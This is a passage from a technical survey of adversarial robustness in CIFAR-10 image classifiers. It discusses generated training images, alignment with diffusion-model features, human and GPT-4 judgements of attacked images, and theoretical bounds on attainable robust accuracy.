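Hu and colleagues explain the gains by the limited capacity of certified networks. Such a network often can't fit even its training images, and it uses much of its capacity to memorise outliers and images close to the boundary between classes. These images do little for robustness, since a small change can push them across the boundary. Adding easier images reduces the share of these hard images and leaves the network more capacity for the rest. Ordinary networks have spare capacity and benefit from the hard images.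 Hu and colleagues use this difference to explain an earlier result in which too many generated images lowered ordinary accuracy on ImageNet.

Some of the ease may come from filtering. Before training, Hu and colleagues discarded the 20% of generated images whose intended labels a classifier was least confident in. This removes mislabelled images, but also correctly labelled ones that are hard to recognise. The classifier had been pretrained on 940 million photographs, so the filter also introduced a little outside information. Filtering the EDM images improved certified accuracy by only 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 points on CIFAR-100, so it explains little of the total gain.

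*Difficulty Controlled Diffusion Model for Synthesizing Effective Training Data* (2024) defines the difficulty of an image as 1 − c, where c is the confidence score from a classifier trained on the target dataset. After fine-tuning on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, the image generator Stable Diffusion mostly produced low-difficulty images. This bias is in the same direction as the one on CIFAR-10, though the dataset and generator are different.

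How easy the generated images are can't fully explain the gains in adversarial training. BigGAN's images are much easier than DDPM's, yet adding them to CIFAR-10 raised robust accuracy far less. Easy images seem to help only if they also resemble real ones.

### Using the diffusion model's features directly

If generated images help by passing on what the generator has learned, one might pass on the same knowledge without adding images. Huang and colleagues do this with the feature alignment behind their benchmark result. For an attacked image x̂ and a slightly noisy copy x_t of the original, they minimise

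$$L_{\mathrm{AT}}-\lambda\,\cos\!\big(g(h_{\mathrm{cls}}(\hat x)),\;h_{\mathrm{diff}}(x_t)\big)$$

L_AT is the usual adversarial training loss, and h_cls and h_diff are the features of the classifier and the diffusion model. The small translating network g is trained together with the classifier, while the diffusion model stays fixed. The cosine is 1 when the two sets of features point in the same direction. With λ = 1.2, alignment improved robust accuracy in every comparison below with the same number of images.

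| Network | Generated images | Epochs | Without alignment | With alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | none | 200 | 55.27% | 57.71% |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 400 | 63.35% | 64.09% |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 2,400 | 67.31% | 67.86% |
| ViT-B/2 | 20 million | 500 | 66.41% | 67.68% |

With a million images, the aligned network did slightly better after 400 epochs than the unaligned one after 800 (63.96%). Alignment lengthens training by only about 4%, far less than doubling the number of epochs does.

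The diffusion model is the same EDM that generated the images, and it learned from the same 50,000 photographs. By the information argument, its features can't give the classifier any information about CIFAR-10 beyond what those photographs and the model's design already contained. The improvement from 67.31% to 67.86% therefore shows that a WRN-28-10 had not learned everything useful even from 20 million generated images. The gain is small but well outside the 0.03-point variation between repeated runs of the aligned network.

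Features from a model with more outside knowledge did not work better. When Huang and colleagues used features from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had learned from a vast number of web images, the WRN-28-10 reached 63.60% with a million generated images, compared with 64.09% with features from EDM. This is not a clean test of the value of new information, because Stable Diffusion was made for much larger pictures and they did not fine-tune it on CIFAR-10. It does show that knowledge extracted from the original 50,000 images can help more than general knowledge in a less suitable form.

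### Why these features help

Huang and colleagues tried a noise-trained classifier as an alternative alignment target to diffusion features. Aligning with it lowered robust accuracy, even though it was about as accurate as a simple classifier using the diffusion features. Diffusion models learn from noisy images, but this result is evidence that their features don't help simply because they tolerate noise.

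Aligning the classifier with the diffusion features also made it less sensitive overall, especially to coarse patterns, where its sensitivity was greatest. Aligning it with the noise-trained classifier made it more sensitive to finer detail. A network can evidently tolerate noise and classify clean images accurately without learning useful features. This comparison does not fully isolate the effect of learning to generate images, though, because the noise-trained classifier was trained at a single noise level and a diffusion model is trained at many.

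On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues also tried features from DINOv3, MAE and CLIP, three widely used pretrained models that are not diffusion models. Training collapsed within a few epochs each time, even after they reduced λ from 1.2 to 0.1.

The diffusion features are useful for guiding adversarial training but are a poor replacement for it, because they are only mildly robust themselves. A classifier that uses them directly withstands small perturbations better than an ordinary network, but it is far less robust than an adversarially trained one at the usual perturbation budget. An earlier method of this type had a reported accuracy of 46.0% under AutoAttack, but it added random noise to each input when classifying. An attack that averages over this randomness cut its accuracy to 17.3%.

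### Fewer dimensions for the classes

Huang and colleagues also examined how generated images change the features a classifier learns. They used principal component analysis to find the directions in which a network's features vary most, kept only the top K directions, and measured how well the network's final layer could still classify the images. They define the classification dimension as the smallest K that preserves 99% of the original clean accuracy, and the robust dimension as the K that gives the highest robust accuracy. Robust accuracy usually peaks at an intermediate K because attacks seem to exploit the less important directions, so discarding some of them helps until useful information is lost too.

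| WRN-28-10 trained with | Classification dimension | Robust dimension |
|---|---|---|
| real images | 14 | 9 |
| real images and alignment | 42 | 22 |
| generated images added | 11 | 11 |
| generated images added and alignment | 15 | 23 |

Training on generated images reduces the classification dimension from 14 to 11, so the network needs fewer directions to tell the classes apart. Ten equally spaced class centres would take nine dimensions, so the network is close to a very simple arrangement. Huang and colleagues suggest that the reduction is connected to generated images being easy to classify, since a set with fewer odd examples can be sorted using fewer features.

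Robustness probably doesn't come from a low classification dimension, because robust accuracy still improves when alignment raises that dimension again, from 11 to 15. Generated images also slightly increase the robust dimension while reducing the classification dimension. These differences of two to four directions are reported without any measure of variation between runs, so only the larger effects of alignment are clearly meaningful.

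They also trained sparse autoencoders, networks that reconstruct a classifier's features from a few active components chosen from a large set. The reconstruction error was lower for classifiers trained with generated images, and alignment reduced it too. Both therefore seem to make features easier to separate into simple parts, even though the two methods have opposite effects on the classification dimension.

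From these results, Huang and colleagues suggest that image quality may not be the most important reason generated images help, contrary to the usual explanation. The controlled experiments partly support them, since even very poor EDM images helped and small improvements to already good ones added little. But going from very poor to good images made a large difference, and so did realism among the DDPM images that Sehwag and colleagues sorted. Quality clearly matters when images are poor, and Huang and colleagues' doubt is more convincing when comparing the best generators.

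## Human judgements and computed bounds on attainable robust accuracy

Better images and longer training can only remove errors that a classifier could in principle avoid. If an attack makes a picture of a horse look like a picture of a dog, a classifier that classifies images as people do will label it "dog", and the benchmark will count that as an error. Bartoldson and colleagues looked for such cases by showing people the attacked images that their best network had misclassified.

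### People and GPT-4 on the attacked images

The network had a robust accuracy of 73.71%, so it misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team classified the attacked versions of these images and then the clean versions. Each time, they had to choose one of the ten classes and mark their confidence as low or high. GPT-4, a general-purpose OpenAI model that accepts images, classified only the attacked versions.

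On average, the three people recognised about 1,675 of the attacked images, or 64%. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that they would also have recognised all 7,371 attacked images that the network classified correctly. Adding the two numbers gives the human accuracy of 90.46%.

| | Attacked images recognised, of 2,629 | Accuracy, all images | Accuracy without invalid images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0 | 73.71% | 79.49% |
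| GPT-4 | 1,160 | 85.31% | – |
| Average person | about 1,675 | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The last column leaves out 727 images that Bartoldson and colleagues called invalid. They called an image valid if at least two of the four judges, GPT-4 included, chose its original class, or if one person chose it with high confidence. For about 284 of the invalid images (39%), most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images deceptive because they clearly show an object of the wrong class. The others are ambiguous and show no clear object.

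The rule only partly guards against lucky guesses. If four judges guessed at random among ten classes, about 5% of images would count as valid. If they could narrow the choice to three classes, including the right one, the figure would be about 41%. The rule can also overcount invalid images, because it doesn't require people to recognise the clean version. Some of the 727 may have been unrecognisable before the attack.

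Leaving out the invalid images was bound to raise the network's score, because the network had misclassified all of them. Nobody checked for invalid images among the 7,371 that it got right, but this matters little for the score. If 5% of those were invalid, leaving them out too would lower the score from 79.49% to 78.6%. Part of the rise in human accuracy is also automatic, because the rule removes images that people got wrong.

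A bigger problem for a revised benchmark is that the list of invalid images depends on the network. AutoAttack computes a new perturbation for each network, so a photograph that became unrecognisable in this study might stay recognisable when the attack targets another network. Dropping it would then hide a real failure. A fair benchmark would need people to judge the attacked images again for every network.

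### How much of the human shortfall the attack explains

People also made mistakes on the clean versions. Bartoldson and colleagues report that average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images. People recognised about 89% of the clean versions if this means percentage points, or about 85% if it means a relative drop. The attack then accounts for roughly 660 or 560, respectively, of the 954 errors on attacked images. That is about 6 of the 9.5 points by which human accuracy falls short of 100%, and the other 3 or 4 would be lost even without the attack.

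The number of mistakes people made on clean images is less surprising given how the study selected the images. The network's clean accuracy was 93.68%, so it had misclassified 632 of the 2,629 images before any attack, and many of these are probably hard for people too. People also saw the clean versions after the attacked ones, which may have made the clean versions easier to recognise and exaggerated the effect of the attack.

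The three people are a small and unusual sample. They worked together, knew the dataset, and could see on the web page how often they were right and agreed with the network. There are enough images that chance differences between them add only about a quarter of a point of uncertainty to the 90.46%. How much other people would differ is unknown. To help answer this, Bartoldson and colleagues put some of the images in a public online quiz.

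Assuming that people classify all 7,371 remaining images correctly also makes the human figure too high. If they misclassified 2% of these images, their accuracy would fall to 89.0%.

The comparison with the network is also uneven, because AutoAttack generated the perturbations to fool the network, not the three people. Bartoldson and colleagues note that, for the same reason, GPT-4's 85.31% doesn't mean it is more robust than their network. An attacker who could search for weak points in human vision would presumably fool the people more often, so their 90.46% is not a robust accuracy in the sense used for networks.

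The images still deceived people, and every participant's accuracy dropped by at least 21%. Bartoldson and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, which found that small perturbations to larger ImageNet photographs can mislead people, especially if the attacked network is robust.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a less formal test with a lecture audience. The audience saw two attacked CIFAR-100 images and a short list of possible classes. Most mistook the house for a road and the sea for a mountain, as the network had. Two images are too few to show how often this happens, and the short list made agreement with the network more likely, but the examples cast doubt on the assumption that people can't notice a change of 8/255.

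### Whether the match with the scaling law is a coincidence

The scaling law of Bartoldson and colleagues gives a limit of 89.8%, close to the human figure, and they take this as support for both numbers. If invalid images caused the limit, a network near that limit would fail almost only on images that people also misread.

The human figure is not a fixed limit, though. If a network has robust accuracy R and people recognise a share h of the attacked images that fool it, the figure is

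$$R+(1-R)\,h$$

In this study, the network's robust accuracy R was 0.737, and the share h of its failures that people recognised was 0.637. If a future network reached 90% and people still recognised 64% of its failures, human accuracy would rise to 96.4%. For human accuracy to stay at 90.46%, people would have to recognise fewer than 5% of those failures. The share would probably fall as networks improve, since the remaining images would be harder, but nobody knows by how much. One could test this by showing people the failures of several increasingly robust networks.

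The study also supports several other estimates of the limit. If a network had to fail on all 727 invalid images and no others, the limit would be 92.7%. Counting only the deceptive images gives about 97.2%, and counting only the errors the attack added gives about 94%. The scaling laws are no more precise, since another formula fitted to mostly the same runs levels off at 86.8%. With so many possible pairs of numbers, a close match between two is weak evidence. Invalid images probably do cause some of the remaining error, but the agreement near 90% seems more likely to be a coincidence.

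### Distances between images of different classes

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance between classes and found no such limit. For every CIFAR-10 training image, they found the nearest training image of another class in the ℓ∞ norm. The closest pair was 0.212 (54/255) apart on a scale from 0 to 1. The smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class was 0.220 (56/255).

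An attacker can move each image by at most 8/255, so two images can be made identical only if they are no more than 16/255 apart. No pair in these comparisons was nearly that close. The classes were also far enough apart on MNIST. On SVHN and a subset of ImageNet, this was true only after Yang and colleagues removed a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.

They then proved that classes separated in this way always allow a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier. Let 𝒳⁽ⁱ⁾ be the set of all images of class i. The classifier measures the distance from an input to each class and chooses the nearest:

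$$g(x)=\arg\min_i\;\mathrm{dist}\big(x,\mathcal{X}^{(i)}\big)$$

For example, a horse photograph has distance 0 from the class of horses and at least 54/255 from every other class. After an attack of 8/255, it is at most 8/255 from the horses and at least 46/255 from every other class, so the classifier still labels it "horse". The proof works whenever classes are at least twice the attack budget apart.

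### How both results can be true

The benchmark counts "horse" as the right answer for every image within the budget of a horse photograph, whatever it looks like. The classifier in the proof gives this answer because it uses only distances to known photographs. A person judges the image by what it shows and may answer "dog". Invalid images therefore limit the accuracy of classifiers that judge images by their content, as people do, but they don't prevent some other classifier from scoring 100%.

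A classifier that relied only on the separation between classes would be strange, because images can be far apart in the ℓ∞ norm and still look the same. If someone copied a horse photograph, changed one colour value of one pixel by 54/255 and labelled the copy "dog", the two images would be as far apart as the closest pair from different classes in CIFAR-10, although hardly anyone could tell them apart. Random labels would also leave the classes well separated, except where the dataset contains near-duplicates. Separation shows that the labels don't contradict each other within the perturbation budget, but it doesn't show that they follow a simple rule.

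The proof also doesn't provide a way to learn the classifier, which depends on where all the images of each class are, including the test images. With only the training images, a new horse photograph might be closer to a training image of a dog than to any training image of a horse. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) similarly attributes the difficulty to learning robust classifiers that generalise well. Yang and colleagues found large gaps between training and test accuracy in the three most robust methods they tried. Adding dropout narrowed the gap for two of them, so the training methods were at least part of the problem.

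Invalid images may even make adversarial training harder. Bartoldson and colleagues show a horse photograph that looks partly like a dog after the ten-step attack used in training. The network has to label this image a horse, which would be easy for the classifier in the proof but may be hard for a network that relies on visible features. The paper gives only one example, so how often this happens in training is unknown.

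The two results could conflict if the full distribution 𝒟 contains images of different classes that are closer together than those Yang and colleagues measured. They point out this possibility themselves, since they measured only a finite set. None of the 10,000 test images was within 16/255 of a training image of another class, so with 95% confidence, fewer than 0.03% of new photographs would be that close to an image of another class in the same training set. But the training set contains only a tiny fraction of all possible photographs. If a deceptive image could also be a real photograph of a dog, then 𝒟 contains dogs within the perturbation budget of a horse, and no classifier can be robustly correct on both.

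### Optimal-transport bounds

How much robust accuracy such conflicts cost depends on how many images they involve. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, worked out the exact minimum for two equally common classes. Two images of different classes conflict if an attacker can turn both into the same image, so any classifier must fail on at least one of them. Given k images of each class, one pairs up as many conflicting images as possible, using each image only once. If this gives m pairs, the lowest robust error that any classifier can achieve on these images is

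$$\min_h L(h)=\frac{m}{2k}$$

With 2,000 images per class and 200 pairs, for example, every classifier has a robust error of at least 5%. Each image can appear in only one pair because a single unusual image may conflict with many others. If one odd-looking dog is close to fifty horses, a classifier can avoid robust errors on all fifty horses by accepting one on the dog. Deceptive images would therefore reduce robust accuracy only slightly if real photographs like them are rare.

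Bhagoji and colleagues calculated the minimum error under attack for classes 3 and 7 of CIFAR-10, which are cats and horses in the usual numbering. For ℓ∞ attacks, it stayed at zero up to a budget of about 0.2, or 51/255. This is more than six times the usual budget of 8/255, which therefore creates no conflict between these images.

The result doesn't rule out conflicts in 𝒟, because larger samples contain closer pairs. The first conflict appeared at a budget of 0.2, so the closest cat and horse were about 0.4 apart. Among all 50,000 training images in the ten classes, Yang and colleagues found two images from different classes only 0.212 apart, which would conflict at a budget of 0.106. That budget is still far above 8/255, but the difference shows how much a minimum error calculated from a few thousand images can understate the error on the full distribution.

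They also compared the minimum with the results of adversarial training under ℓ2 attacks, where conflicts appear at the budgets they tested. The networks' robust error exceeded the minimum even on the images used to calculate it, and training on CIFAR-10 no longer converged above an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, which is far larger than those in common use. Still, a shortage of samples can't explain errors on images that the network has trained on, so the excess error must have come from the training method or the network.

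Later work extends these bounds. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) derives formulas for the lowest possible error under more general attacks, and some of these formulas are based on the geometry of high-dimensional distributions. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, extend the calculation to any number of classes. They use a hypergraph, a network whose links can join more than two points, to record which groups of images conflict. The exact calculation requires a lot of computation, so they developed faster versions that give a range for the answer. For the CIFAR-10 training images at 8/255, the distances that Yang and colleagues measured show that no two images of different classes conflict, so the lowest possible robust error on them is zero.

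### Bayes-error bounds on certified accuracy

Zhang and Sun (2024) derive a much stricter limit in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*. They calculate that certified accuracy, which counts only provably robust predictions, can't exceed 67.49% on CIFAR-10, even with a small ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. The best method they cite had reached 62.84% by 2023.

The Bayes error is the lowest error that any classifier can achieve on unmodified inputs. It is above zero if some inputs could belong to more than one class. Zhang and Sun represent the demand for robustness by spreading each input, together with its label, evenly over all points within the budget. They prove that this can never reduce the Bayes error. On Moons, an artificial dataset of two crescents whose distribution is known exactly, the Bayes error rises from 8.54% to 9.24%. They then calculate the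 unavoidable robust error as

$$\zeta=\int_K q(x)\,dx+\int_{\text{outside }K}\Big(1-\max_k q(k\mid x)\Big)\,q(x)\,dx$$

Here q is the spread-out distribution, and K contains the points from which an attack can reach regions with different most likely classes. The formula counts every point in K as an error and adds the uncertainty about labels outside K. On Moons it gives a limit of 85.72%, and a small network reached a certified accuracy of 84.24%.

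For inputs from the original distribution, however, the formula is too strict because it applies the budget twice. Suppose every input of class A is at position 0 on a line, every input of class B is at position 5, and the budget is 2. A boundary at 2.5 withstands every attack, since the attacker can move A only as far as 2 and B only as far as 3. The formula first spreads A from −2 to 2 and B from 3 to 7. It then allows an attacker to move these points by another 2, so K runs from 1 to 4 and contains a quarter of each class. The formula therefore gives an unavoidable error of 25%, although the boundary at 2.5 makes no errors.

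On CIFAR-10, the estimate of the distribution matters even more. Zhang and Sun use kernel density estimation, which replaces every image with a smooth bump and adds the bumps together. Images of different classes are at least 54/255 apart, so without the bumps, spreading the training images by 2/255 twice would create no overlap between classes, and the formula would give an error of zero. The error of about 32.5% must therefore come from the bumps, whose width is chosen during estimation. The bumps may represent real photographs missing from the dataset, but 50,000 images are far too few to check this in 3,072 dimensions.

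Zhang and Sun also consider a stricter definition, under which any image with an uncertain label counts as an error. They note that in one relabelling study, people disagreed about the labels of more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images, which would by itself put the limit below 67%. But the benchmark gives each image a single label, and ordinary networks match that label on more than 95% of clean test images, so this definition describes a different task.

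The benchmark record also makes the 67.49% limit hard to believe. Wu and colleagues reported 74.97% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, and an image that withstands every attack at 8/255 also withstands every attack at 2/255. Zhang and Sun derive their limit from the data alone and apply it to every possible classifier, so it should hold for this network's true robust accuracy, even though the network has no certificate and its result doesn't directly contradict a limit on certified accuracy. For the limit to hold, AutoAttack must have missed successful attacks within 2/255 on at least 7.5% of the test images while searching with four times that budget, and it is much more likely that the limit is too low.
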